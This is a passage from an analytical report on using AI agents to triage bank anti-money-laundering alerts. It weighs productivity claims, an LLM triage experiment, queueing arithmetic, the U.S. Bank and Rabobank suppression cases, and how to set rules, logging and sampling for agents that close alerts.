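McKinsey's figures from October 2026 are lower, but it presents them as results that banks have achieved. According to The Tribune, McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time in transaction-monitoring investigations by more than 40 percent, and it puts the potential saving at 30 to 50 percent. That is close to what one would expect if agents gathered the data and people kept most of the judgement. McKinsey sells advice on these projects, so its figures need independent confirmation.

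CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news summary of a second October report, adds that productivity roughly doubled in the deployments McKinsey worked on, with equal or better quality. Most of that experience came from European banks in 2025 and 2026. The gain is well above McKinsey's earlier estimate for tools that only assist investigators, but below the low end of its estimate for agents.

FNBO, a US bank based in Omaha, claims a similar figure, saying that its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Research is only part of a review, so total review time may fall by less than half.

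| Organisation | Time saved | Cases in the same time | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgamated Bank, Level 1 | Over 90% | Over 10 times as many | Projected by the bank |
| Amalgamated Bank, Level 2 | About 98% | About 50 times as many | Projected by the bank |
| Genpact's customers, Level 1 | Up to 80% | Up to 5 times as many | Projected by the vendor |
| McKinsey's client banks | Over 40% | Over 1.6 times as many | Reported as achieved by the consultancy |
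| FNBO, research only | About 50% | About twice as many | Reported as achieved by the bank |

The third column is simple arithmetic that assumes staff spend all the time they save on further cases. The projected gains are several times larger than the reported ones. The organisations may be measuring different parts of the work, but a bank planning its staffing would be wise to start from the last two rows.

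Commerzbank says all judgements remain with its team, which fits the recommend-only tier. Outsiders can learn from this who is responsible, but not how often staff disagree with the agent or how long they spend on each proposal.

McKinsey also found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when it checked both against predefined checklists. Agents used the same period of transactions and the same structure each time. This consistency helps reviewers find information and compare cases, but a complete report can still have the wrong conclusion.

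The conclusions may be less consistent. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that agents in published evaluations gave the same answer to the same input 72 to 100 percent of the time. One bank set minimums of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent consistency for customer onboarding. An agent that barely met the accuracy minimum could be wrong about one file in five, which is tolerable only if a person actually checks each file.

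Consistency is a useful measure because a bank can check it without knowing the right answer. The bank can run the agent on the restaurant alert five times and see whether the proposal changes. If it does, at least one proposal is wrong, and the analyst should know that before deciding. The test misses errors that the agent repeats every time, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that its proposals are right.

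According to CafeF, McKinsey found AI weaker at tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether behaviour is plausible or whether a negative news story concerns the right person. Many alerts depend on these judgements. An agent can establish that the restaurant's deposits doubled in June, but judging whether a busy season explains the increase is harder. The analyst's time is probably best spent on that question.

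### A test of the recommendations

Most of these figures concern speed, but *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, published in April 2026, examines the quality of the proposals. Its main data set, SynthAML10, contains over 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts. The data set's creators fitted a statistical model to confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord and used it to generate new records. The experiment also uses AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among artificial payments.

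Each method had to dismiss, keep monitoring or escalate each alert. The researchers trained the methods on the earliest 70 percent of alerts, tuned them on the next 10 percent and tested them on the latest 20 percent. Splitting the alerts by date prevents a method from learning from future cases, which a bank would not have.

The full system first retrieves a small bundle of evidence containing a set number each of policies, customer details, transactions and similar past cases. A language model then proposes an outcome and writes a rationale that may cite only this bundle. A checking program looks for citations to records that do not exist and for amounts or dates that conflict with the evidence, and it sends faulty drafts back for correction.

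The last step is a set of counterfactual checks, which change or remove a fact and run the model again. Suppose the model escalates the restaurant alert and its explanation cites deposits that stay just under the reporting threshold. If the model still escalates with the same confidence after the check removes that pattern, the pattern was probably not the reason for the escalation. A good system should also stop citing a record once the check has removed it.

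The researchers compared this system with fixed rules, two conventional machine-learning methods, a language model without retrieval, and one with retrieval but no counterfactual checks. The following numbers, for every 100 suspicious alerts, are calculated from their published precision and recall scores.

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated with them |
|---|---|---|
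| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 |
| Decision trees on summary data | 66 | 91 |
| Neural network on the payment graph | 71 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieval | 73 | 76 |
| Full system | 75 | 67 |

Retrieval made the largest difference, taking the language model from worse than both conventional methods to slightly better than either. The counterfactual checks added a smaller gain. The fixed rules still caught more of the suspicious alerts than any other method, but they escalated more than five times as many innocent ones as the full system.

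The full system missed 25 of every 100 suspicious alerts. An agent with that record could not safely close alerts alone, since the earlier break-even example required it to catch about 99 percent. In a recommend-only tier, the result depends on what analysts do with those 25. If they accept a share *a* of the wrong proposals and never reject a correct escalation, the agent and analyst together miss

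0.25 × *a*

of the suspicious alerts. Suppose an analyst working alone would miss 20 percent. The pair does better only if *a* is below 80 percent. If analysts approve by reflex, *a* is 100 percent and the pair misses 25 percent, so the bank would have caught more without the agent. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee that adding an agent is safe, even when the agent has no power to act.

### How far analysts can trust the reasons

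The experiment also measured the quality of the rationales.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that refer to a real record in the bundle | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited record supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of wrong amounts, totals or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy claims | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Correct response when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |

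The first two rows show that 98 percent of the full system's citations led to a real record, but the record supported only 88 percent of the sentences. This difference matters to an analyst because a ten-sentence rationale would contain, on average, about one sentence that its source does not support. Products such as FIS's link each statement to its source, which makes checking quicker, but the link alone does not show that the statement is true.

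The last row shows that when the researchers removed evidence the full system had presented as critical, the system failed to adjust properly in about a quarter of cases. An analyst who checks the stated reasons may therefore be checking reasons that had little to do with the proposal. It would be safer to form a view from the transactions before reading the rationale, although that gives up some of the time saved.

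### What artificial alerts cannot show

Artificial data has an advantage over a bank's own records because researchers know which payments are laundering. In AMLSim, the simulator put those payments there, whereas a bank has only its analysts' opinions. But the simulator contains only patterns that somebody programmed, so tests on it cannot show how an agent would handle a scheme that nobody has described yet.

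The evidence is also tidier than in a bank. SynthAML10 contains only a table of transactions and a table of alerts, so the researchers had to write the policy documents and generate standard case summaries. Real case notes contain abbreviations, contradictions and guesses by people who have since left. An agent investigating the restaurant might find an old note reading "spoke to owner, all fine", and the experiment gives little indication of how much weight the agent would give that note.

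Public data from real transactions does not fill the gap. The researchers considered Elliptic, a set of anonymised Bitcoin transactions labelled legal or illegal, as an optional extra check. Its payments are real, but because they are anonymous, researchers cannot use them to test whether an agent understands a customer's business.

No analysts took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how much time the recommendations save, how often people would reject them, or whether the rationales help anyone notice a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that review by experienced investigators would be a stronger test than their automatic scores. They tried two language models, one large and one cheaper, but published a single set of results without saying which model or data set produced it. The differences of two or three alerts between the best methods could easily disappear in another test.

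Running every check takes time and money because the system has to call the language model repeatedly. The researchers suggest giving each alert a cheap score first and sending only the riskiest or most ambiguous ones through the full process. That makes sense for finding criminals quickly, but it means the alerts an agent is most likely to propose closing would get the weakest checks.

The researchers recommend that banks wanting better evidence first test the system on their own past alerts in shadow mode, where its proposals affect no cases, and then use it live with human approval. A bank could also have experienced investigators decide a sample of the same alerts without seeing the proposals. This would let the bank estimate how often the agent misses suspicious activity and how often its own staff do. It needs both estimates to judge whether the agent's recommendations will help.

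## Whether escalation-only designs move the bottleneck

At most banks, at least nine in ten alerts end in closure. If an agent can escalate alerts on its own but only a person can close them, the agent spares first-level analysts only the few alerts it escalates. The bottleneck objection to escalation-only designs is that the agent finishes its work in minutes, but the alert then waits for the same people as before.

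Vendors whose agents can close alerts have the most reason to make this argument. An article on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, uses it to promote AI Forensics, a family of agents from the vendor Flagright. In its example, ten analysts can barely keep up with 1,000 alerts a week, and the number rises to 5,000 as the bank grows. The article argues that the usual remedies fall short because hiring cannot keep pace with payment volumes, regulators limit how far a bank can relax its rules, and a better detection model still leaves thousands of alerts to investigate. Flagright has a commercial interest in these claims, but readers can check the arithmetic behind the argument themselves.

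### A week of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a week, a first-level review takes 30 minutes, and 5 percent of the alerts deserve escalation. All the figures in this example are invented. The last column is based on 30 productive hours per analyst per week, or six a day, the same figure Nahimana and Gaba use in their workload estimates.

| Design | Alerts people review | Minutes each | First-level hours | Analysts needed |
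|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 10,000 | 30 | 5,000 | 167 |
| Agent escalates alone, without mistakes | 9,500 | 30 | 4,750 | 158 |
| Agent recommends, halving review time | 10,000 | 15 | 2,500 | 83 |
| Agent recommends and also escalates alone | 9,500 | 15 | 2,375 | 79 |
| Agent closes 70 percent, the rest take half the time | 3,000 | 15 | 750 | 25 |
| Agent closes 70 percent, the rest are harder | 3,000 | 30 | 1,500 | 50 |

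The agent in the second row escalates all 500 suspicious alerts and no others, yet it saves only 250 hours. The share of hours saved cannot exceed the share of alerts that deserve escalation. At the community bank in the GAO study, where about 7,000 alerts led to 60 investigations, the saving would be less than 1 percent.

Recommendations save ten times as much because they shorten every review. An escalation-only agent normally also prepares files for the alerts it doesn't escalate, so a bank that adopts the design would probably have savings closer to the fourth row than the second. The objection is therefore right that permission to escalate adds little, only 125 hours beyond what the recommendations already save, but it doesn't follow that the agent is useless.

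Letting the agent close alerts saves still more time. The amount depends on how hard the remaining 3,000 alerts are, and they will probably be harder than average because the agent has handled the easy ones. Compared with the fourth row, the imaginary bank saves between 875 and 1,625 more hours a week, or the work of 29 to 54 analysts, minus the time it spends checking the agent's closures. It gives up this saving if it requires a person for every closure.

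### How much a better file can save

FIS, which sells a recommend-only agent, sees a different bottleneck. Its head of fraud and financial crime, Stan Szwalbenest, said in The Paypers that investigations are slow because evidence is scattered across systems and banks treat all alerts alike, not because analysts lack judgement. If he is right, giving analysts a better case file would remove much of the problem without letting the agent decide anything.

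There is a limit to what that can achieve. If gathering evidence takes a share *g* of the review and the agent does all of it, an analyst's output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 40 to 60 percent, as AnChain.AI estimates, the factor is between 1.7 and 2.5. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. The analyst also has to check the agent's work, and if that takes a tenth of the original review time, the factor drops to between 1.4 and 2.

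Banks and consultancies report having achieved savings roughly in this range. McKinsey's client banks increased output by a factor of more than 1.6. FNBO halved only its research time, so if research is 40 to 60 percent of a review, its output rose by a factor of 1.25 to 1.4.

The projected savings far exceed the limit. Amalgamated Bank's projected saving for Level 1 would leave under three minutes of a 30-minute review for analysis, judgement and writing.

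Flagright's claim leaves analysts even less time. The HackerNoon article says reviews will drop from ten minutes or more to under one, with an analyst still making the decision. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, which is enough for the agent's summary but not for the records behind it. A cut from ten minutes to one would also let a team clear ten times as many alerts, but the article claims only five times. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Flagright's chief technology officer, Madhu Nadig, described a smaller cut, from about five minutes to perhaps one. That would match the fivefold claim, but he gave no measurements from a bank.

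The HackerNoon article contains a better argument for large savings. It says that analysts recognise a false positive within 30 seconds of opening the case and spend the rest of the review documenting an investigation. If that is true, judgement takes 5 percent of a ten-minute review, and an agent that did everything else would let analysts review 20 times as many cases without spending less time judging each one.

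This is plausible for many alerts, but a full review is partly meant to catch the ones that look innocent after 30 seconds. An analyst may recognise a restaurant's busy season immediately and only later notice that the owner used three branches on the same day. A bank could test the claim by asking analysts to record a guess after 30 seconds and comparing it with their final decision. If the two almost never differ, the bank can shorten reviews with little risk, but if they differ in 2 percent of cases, those may well be the cases that justify having a first-level review.

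### Waiting times near full capacity

Hours of work are only part of the problem, because what delays an investigation is the wait before anyone starts. Suppose alerts arrive at random, their review times vary widely, and one reviewer takes them in order. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins, measured in average review lengths, is

*u* / (1 − *u*)

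When the reviewer is busy 50 percent of the time, an alert waits as long as one review takes. The wait grows to 5.7 reviews at 85 percent and 19 at 95 percent. It rises so steeply because alerts come in bunches and the reviewer needs spare time to clear each bunch. Going from 85 to 95 percent adds little work but cuts the spare time by two-thirds, from 15 percent to 5 percent.

An escalation-only agent can cut waiting times by a larger percentage than it cuts reviewers' work. If a faultless agent removes 5 percent of the alerts, a reviewer goes from 95 percent busy to about 90 percent, and the average wait falls from the length of 19 reviews to about 9, as long as the bank doesn't cut staff to match. The agent does almost nothing for a team that receives more work than it can finish. In Flagright's example, analysts with five times as many alerts as they can handle would still have 4.75 times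 as many.

Needless escalations lengthen the wait for the second-level team. For example, a specialist investigator with 30 productive hours a week can finish 10 cases if they average three hours each, which is within Sanction Scanner's range of two to eight. With 8.5 new cases a week, the investigator is busy 85 percent of the time and a new case waits about 17 working hours. One extra case a week raises those figures to 95 percent and 57 working hours, or almost two weeks. With two extra cases a week, the queue keeps growing because cases arrive faster than the investigator can finish them.

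A large team with a shared queue copes better when alerts arrive in bunches, so waits stay short until the team is very close to capacity, but it still needs enough people for the total workload. In the tests in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the full system escalated 67 innocent alerts for every 75 suspicious ones. At the same rates, an agent at the imaginary bank would escalate 375 of the 500 suspicious alerts and about 335 innocent ones. Skipping first-level review of these 710 alerts would save 355 hours, but investigators would spend about 1,005 hours dismissing the innocent ones, which is the full working time of 34 people.

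That comparison is rough, because the ratio depends on how common suspicious alerts are in the queue and analysts would have escalated some of the 335 themselves. But on these timings, the bank saves hours only if at least five in six of the agent's escalations are right. Below that, the design moves the bottleneck from cheaper staff to more expensive ones, though it may still be worthwhile if the agent finds criminals the analysts would have missed.

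Agents that close alerts can overload investigators too. Nadig told PYMNTS that agents could work through the low-risk alerts in a backlog of 100,000 within minutes. If 5 percent of the backlog needs escalation, clearing it that quickly would send 5,000 cases to the second level at once. At three hours per case, a team of 50 would need ten weeks to investigate them and could not take new cases during that time.

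### Putting the riskiest alerts first

A bank that keeps every closure for people can still let software decide the order of the queue. *DKFraudNet*, a paper on detecting fraudulent users, gives a way to measure how well this works. If reviewers have time only for the top share *b* of a ranked list, the coverage is

*C*(*b*) = fraud cases in the top share *b* / all fraud cases

Suppose the top 3,000 of the 10,000 alerts contain 475 of the 500 suspicious ones, so that *C*(0.3) is 95 percent. If the bank has enough staff to finish the list by Friday, analysts who start at the top on Monday will have seen those 475 by the middle of Tuesday. This largely prevents serious cases from waiting behind harmless ones, which is the worst effect of a long queue.

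Ranking addresses the complaint about delay but not the one about cost, because it doesn't save any review hours. The other 7,000 alerts still take 3,500 hours to review, and 25 of them, or 0.36 percent, are suspicious. That is six times the break-even rate in the earlier cost example, so the bank has no good case for skipping these alerts.

Researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, have studied how to use a limited number of reviewers. For *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), they created a data set of artificial bank-account applications and 50 simulated fraud analysts, each with a maximum number of cases per batch. In their simplest method, a model scores the applications and the system refuses the riskiest 5 percent. It assigns the next-riskiest to analysts at random until they reach their limits, and accepts the rest. The researchers added up the errors,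 giving a wrong refusal about a nineteenth of the weight of a wrong acceptance.

The model alone scored 918 (lower is better). Adding a mixed team of analysts reduced the score to between 746 and 768. Letting analysts review up to half of the applications instead of a fifth barely changed the score, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the riskier cases. More elaborate methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes did slightly worse with mixed teams, at 765 to 790, but better with teams whose members shared a simple habit.

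One such habit was relying heavily on the model's score. Simple ranking scored about 815 with these analysts and about 740 with standard analysts, where lower is better. The analysts who relied on the score improved the model's performance by little more than half as much as standard analysts did. In the simulation, reviewers who tend to approve whatever the software suggests were therefore a poor use of scarce hours.

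A later method from the same company, DeCCaF, predicts each analyst's mistakes more successfully. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes how it learns from past decisions how likely each reviewer is to be right about a given alert, and then plans the whole batch together. In simplified form, it chooses a reviewer *r*(*i*) for each alert *i* to maximise

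Σ P(*r*(*i*) is right about alert *i*)

while giving no reviewer more alerts than they have time for. It also gives more weight to the costlier mistakes. Planning the batch together matters because otherwise the best analyst would receive everything. In tests with nine simulated analysts and a model, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. It did better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios, with no clear winner in the sixth.

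The researchers point out that an analyst who receives the hardest cases will make more mistakes and may look worse in a performance review. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that analysts can be compared fairly. Analysts would face the same problem at a bank whose agents take all the easy alerts.

Both experiments used simulated people and account applications, so a compliance team shouldn't expect the same percentages. In *FiFAR*, the system accepts every application that analysts have no time for, and in the DeCCaF tests a model alone decides about a tenth of the alerts. Doing the same with money-laundering alerts would mean closing some without human review. An escalation-only bank could use these methods to assign its alerts better, but it would still need enough analyst hours to review them all.

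### Cutting alerts at the source

If better monitoring rules let the imaginary bank remove 20 percent of its alerts without losing any suspicious ones, they would save 1,000 hours a week, four times as much as the faultless escalation-only agent. Adding recommendations that halve review time would cut the weekly total to 2,000 hours. Letting the agent escalate the 500 suspicious alerts on its own would cut it to 1,875, only 375 hours more than in the less favourable case with an agent that closes alerts. Flagright is therefore too quick to dismiss tuning as help at the margins.

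It is hard to remove only innocent alerts. Nahimana and Gaba estimate that their scoring model would cut investigators' workload about a thousandfold compared with conventional rules, but at that setting it catches only about 3.8 percent of the laundering in their data. They offer the model as a way to find the cases most likely to be laundering, not to catch most of the laundering.

People can also approve rules instead of alerts. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board cites a case from the Board's report in which an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and bank staff approve each one before use. One approval can then affect thousands of alerts. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, accepts that people cannot review agents' decisions in real time at scale, but draws a different conclusion from Flagright's. She wants language models to propose actions and separate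 software to authorise them under rules the bank has approved. People would write those rules and handle the cases the software refers to them.

Sprung has a patent application pending on parts of this design and claims no results comparing it with other designs. It could work for alert closures where the conditions are plain facts, such as the customer's risk rating or the total amount. A fixed rule cannot judge whether a busy season explains the restaurant's deposits, so alerts like that would return to the analysts' queue.

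### U.S. Bank's alert caps

Under the FFIEC manual, examiners look for banks that set their alert volume to fit their staffing levels. In February 2018, US authorities penalised U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, for having done this for years. Its parent company agreed to the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York as part of a deferred prosecution agreement.

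The bank's monitoring software gave each transaction a score for how unusual it was. The bank set a fixed number of alerts per month instead of reviewing everything above a certain score. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. It also ran 22 rules for specific patterns and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, over 57,000 customers triggered alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

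Staff tested samples of alerts from just below the cut-off, so they knew the caps left suspicious activity uninvestigated. A 2009 memo reported that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to a SAR (the memo gave this as 26 percent, but it is 36). By late 2011, between 30 and 80 percent of the sampled alerts were leading to SARs, depending on the rule. Employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough people to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests, and an employee wrote a false reason in the minutes.

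A new compliance officer later ordered staff to end the monthly limit on score-based alerts. They replaced it with score thresholds set to produce about 500 alerts a month, so the number barely changed. The thresholds still served as a staffing limit, though they could look like a judgement about risk.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes another shortcut. For 90 days after an account triggered an alert, the software suppressed new ones from the bank's rules, however suspicious the activity. A review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. It may be sensible to let agents start by closing duplicate alerts, as a consultant on the Castellum.AI panel suggested, but only if the agent checks that the new alert concerns the same deposits and not just the same customer.

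The bank eventually rechecked six months of transactions with these restrictions removed. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, this produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs. Almost 9 percent of the alerts led to a report, roughly twice the rate at the large banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey. Reviewing the alerts as they arose, at 30 minutes each, would have taken about 16 more analysts, not counting the time to investigate and write the reports.

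The penalties totalled $613 million (Paul, Weiss, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions*, 2018). The parent agreed to pay $528 million, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. FinCEN assessed $185 million but collected $70 million, because it counted payments under the prosecutors' deal towards the rest. The Federal Reserve Board (2018) added $15 million. The penalties were for the caps and also for the bank's failures to monitor money transfers by people who weren't its customers and to report a customer who was laundering the proceeds of illegal loans.

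The authorities treated staffing as a failure in its own right. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) asked a court to make the bank meet with FinCEN annually for two years and explain why its resources were sufficient. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

This case supports the bottleneck objection, because a bank with too many alerts needs more capacity and agents can provide it. But agents also make it easier to repeat U.S. Bank's mistake of letting staffing determine how many alerts people see. If the imaginary bank has 50 analysts and sets its agent's confidence threshold so that exactly 3,000 alerts a week remain for them, it makes the same mistake, except that each closed alert now comes with a well-written reason. The bank should choose the threshold from tests of the agent's errors and only then work out how many analysts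 it needs.

### Delays that people can see

The remaining defence of escalation-only designs is that a queue is visible. Anyone can count overdue alerts and see how old they are, whereas a wrong closure looks the same as a correct one. U.S. Bank's experience gives this some support. The alerts it suppressed never joined a queue, so examiners had no backlog to ask about, and bank officials could conceal the caps for years.

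Visibility helps only if somebody responds. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", received no answer and sent a similar memo the following April. Several months later the bank hired two investigators. Delay also does harm because a launderer can keep moving money while the alert waits, and a long queue gives analysts a reason to approve the agent's proposals without reading them.

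A rough way to compare the two kinds of harm is to add up how long suspicious activity goes unnoticed. If the escalation-only bank has a two-week queue, its 500 suspicious alerts each week add up to 1,000 weeks of delay. If a closing agent has no queue but wrongly closes five suspicious alerts a week, and each of those customers goes unnoticed for four years, the total is 1,040 weeks. On these invented figures, the two designs do about equal harm.

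If ranking cuts the wait for suspicious alerts from two weeks to two working days, their total delay falls to 200 weeks and the visible queue is much safer. But if the queue grows to ten weeks without ranking, the total delay reaches 5,000 weeks, and even an agent that wrongly closes 20 suspicious alerts a week would do less harm. A bank that keeps all closures for people therefore needs a maximum age for its alerts and a budget for extra reviewers when the queue exceeds it.

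## Agents that close low-risk alerts alone

Suppose the restaurant owner makes four more cash deposits totaling $12,000 a few weeks after the first ten, and the monitoring software raises a new alert. The sample matrix lets the agent close this alert alone because the amount is under $15,000 and the customer is low-risk with no earlier SAR. The agent compares the deposits with last year's, finds the same seasonal pattern, records its reasons and closes the alert. No analyst sees it unless the bank picks it for a random check.

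But if the $15,000 limit covers all the customer's alerts from the past 90 days, the total is $42,000 and a person has to decide. How safely an agent can close alerts alone depends heavily on details like this, which the bank has to settle before the agent reads the case.

### Automatic closure before agents

Banks postponed and closed alerts automatically before they had agents. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Perspectives on Best Practices* (2024), written by a working group of nine banks, describes models that rank money-laundering alerts by how likely they are to matter. Analysts review the top of the list first. The rest may get a slower review or go into "hibernation", which in effect closes an alert if nothing later reactivates it. *Industry Perspectives* advises banks to consider what new risks could arise from hibernation and whether they have safeguards against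 them.

One bank in the paper lets a model release payments that its anti-scam rules have flagged. The model scores each payment within 10 milliseconds, and the bank combines the score with the amount and the rules that the payment triggered to decide whether to block, delay or release it. The model releases the payments behind 12 to 15 percent of the rule-based alerts because it ranks them as very low risk. The bank reports this share as an observed result but doesn't say how many of those payments turned out to be scams. It could probably find out from victims' complaints, but money laundering rarely produces any, so the same method is harder to check there.

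Another bank replaced its monitoring rules with a machine-learning model for two groups of customers. Alerts fell by 60 to 80 percent, and the share that led to a report rose by "more than 2-3 times". To keep the number of reports constant, that share would have to rise to 2.5 times its earlier level after a 60 percent cut and to five times after an 80 percent cut. The bank says its reports increased, which is more plausible if the cut was closer to 60 percent. A model like this also prevents some alerts from being raised, so a check of closed alerts cannot find its mistakes.

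Most of the available accounts of agents in name screening come from vendors and consultancies, and none names a bank. *Agentic AI*, from the vendor Castellum.AI, describes an agent that compares details such as birth dates and locations and can close obvious false matches itself. Name matches are better suited than most alerts to being closed by an agent alone because a person can check those details quickly. It is much harder to check whether a busy season explains a restaurant's deposits.

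### Rabobank's verified list

A US case from 2018 shows how an exemption from review can go wrong even without AI. Rabobank National Association, the Californian subsidiary of a Dutch bank, took in large amounts of cash at branches near the Mexican border. According to the Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*, the bank told staff that transactions by customers on its "Verified List" needed no further review, even if a transaction raised an alert or the customer's activity had changed dramatically since verification.

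The list grew from fewer than 10 customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012 because managers told staff to expand it aggressively. The customers' circumstances changed as the list grew. According to Paul, Weiss' *Rabobank Pleads Guilty to Obstructing OCC Supervision*, Mexico restricted cash dollar deposits at its banks in June 2010, and a large influx of new accounts and cash followed at Rabobank's branches on the US side of the border.

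Rabobank's monitoring software kept raising alerts, but the bank admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that its policies had "precluded and suppressed" investigations of them. It had failed to report at least $368.7 million in suspicious transactions on time or at all, and it forfeited the same amount. It pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct its regulator, from which executives had tried to hide the failures.

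The Rabobank case shows what rules for automated closure should avoid. The bank exempted customers who had once looked harmless, instead of individual alerts, so almost anything they did later could escape review, even if their behaviour changed. The bank also instructed staff to add more customers to the exemption list. Its managers knew about the risks, so the case is not evidence that automated closure fails when a bank acts in good faith.

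An agent could create a similar list by accident. If it treats its closure of the restaurant's last three alerts as evidence for closing the fourth, one mistaken closure makes others more likely. Castellum.AI advises buyers to ask whether an agent relies on its earlier decisions about the same person or handles each alert separately. For the closing tier, it is safer to let the agent look up the facts in an old case but not count the old closure as a reason to close the new alert.

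### Defining "low-risk" before the investigation

If a bank tells its agent to investigate every alert and close the ones it finds to be low-risk, the instruction puts no limit on what the agent can close, because the agent decides which alerts are low-risk, including those it has misunderstood. Any change to the agent would also change which alerts count as low-risk, so the bank couldn't compare one month's error rate with another's.

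The alternative is to define the category with facts that other systems record before the agent starts and that the agent cannot edit. Ordinary software checks those facts and decides whether the agent may close the alert. An alert can still go to a person because of something the agent finds while investigating, such as a news story about the owner, but nothing it finds can bring an excluded alert back into the category.

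The table gives illustrative conditions that are stricter than those in the sample matrix. Any one entry in the last column excludes an alert, whatever its score.

| Fact checked first | Agent may close | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Alert type | Duplicate alert, small structuring alert, name match on a customer file | Terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, trade-based laundering, shell companies |
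| Customer's risk rating | Low for at least a year | Medium or high, or changed within the year |
| Age of the account | Over 12 months | 12 months or less |
| Total of the customer's alerts in 90 days | Under $15,000 | $15,000 or more |
| Earlier SARs or police requests | None | Any |
| Open fraud, screening or due diligence cases | None | Any |
| Address, phone number or owner shared with a reported customer | None | Any |
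| Required records | All available | Any missing |

The account-age condition would have excluded a case in the Singapore paper of a new customer who began moving money for criminals two weeks after opening an account. The condition about open cases may be harder to apply. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, monitoring, name screening, due diligence and fraud teams often use unconnected case systems. If the software has no access to the fraud team's cases, it should treat the information as missing and send the alert to a person.

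A bank also has to choose the category based on risk, not convenience. U.S. Bank didn't monitor Western Union transfers by non-customers, even though more than 40 percent of the Western Union transactions in 2013 involved countries on the bank's own high-risk lists, according to Steptoe's *Criminal Enforcement and Significant Penalties Continue in Big Bank AML Cases*.

The category of alerts an agent handles can matter more than how good it is at catching reportable ones. In the earlier break-even example, where 4 percent of alerts were reportable, an agent had to catch about 99 percent of them to keep wrong closures below 0.06 percent. In a category where 0.1 percent of alerts are reportable, it has to catch about 40 percent of them. If it caught 75 percent, like the full system in the triage test, its wrong closures would be 0.025 percent.

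That calculation is optimistic, because a suspicious alert that meets all the conditions for low risk probably looks more innocent than most and is easier to miss. The 0.1 percent would also come from analysts' past decisions, which leave out any suspicious alerts they missed. Still, the calculation suggests that a bank with a mediocre agent should first try to narrow the category, which may be easier than improving the agent.

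### Recording and reopening closures

When an agent closes an alert, the bank needs to keep more than the agent's written explanation. Castellum.AI recommends a log of the data the agent used, the tools it called, any further facts it reviewed, its reasoning and its confidence. The bank should also record the version of the agent and its instructions, and the value of each eligibility condition when the alert was closed, because a customer who was low-risk in March may be high-risk by June.

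A short reason code also makes similar errors easier to find. Suppose the code for the restaurant alert is "seasonal increase, matches last year", and a reviewer later finds that last year's deposits belonged to a previous owner. The bank can use the code to find every other closure that rests on the same comparison, instead of searching thousands of explanations that are all worded slightly differently.

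A person who reopens an alert should start from the source records and then look at the customer's other closures, which may contain the same mistake. Events such as a SAR on the customer, a police request, a new sanctions listing or a change in the risk rating should automatically reopen recent closures. The bank can program these triggers, which catch cases that random checks miss.

Castellum.AI also suggests asking whether the vendor can restore an earlier version of the model if performance gets worse. Restoring the earlier version would prevent more mistakes by the new one, but the alerts the new version had wrongly closed would stay closed. To find them, the bank would have to use the version number in the log to identify the alerts the new version closed, then review those separately.

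### How many closures to check

Unit21's closing level has a person review a random sample of what the agent closed. If *n* randomly chosen closures contain no mistakes, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of wrong closures is about

3 / *n*

Using a shortcut for the earlier sampling formula, a bank that finds no errors in a sample of 300 closures can conclude only that fewer than 1 percent of all closures are wrong. It would need to find no errors in a sample of 5,000 to conclude that the error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.06 percent.

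A good agent can easily fail this test. Suppose its true rate is 0.02 percent, a third of the limit. The chance that 5,000 random closures contain no mistakes is

(1 − 0.0002)^5,000 ≈ 0.37

so the agent passes only about 37 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would need a true rate of about one wrong closure in 100,000. The bank can make the test fairer by allowing a few mistakes in a larger sample.

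| Wrong closures allowed | Closures to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% | Hours, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 5,000 | 37% | 2,500 |
| 1 | About 7,900 | 53% | 3,950 |
| 3 | About 12,900 | 74% | 6,450 |
| 5 | About 17,500 | 86% | 8,750 |

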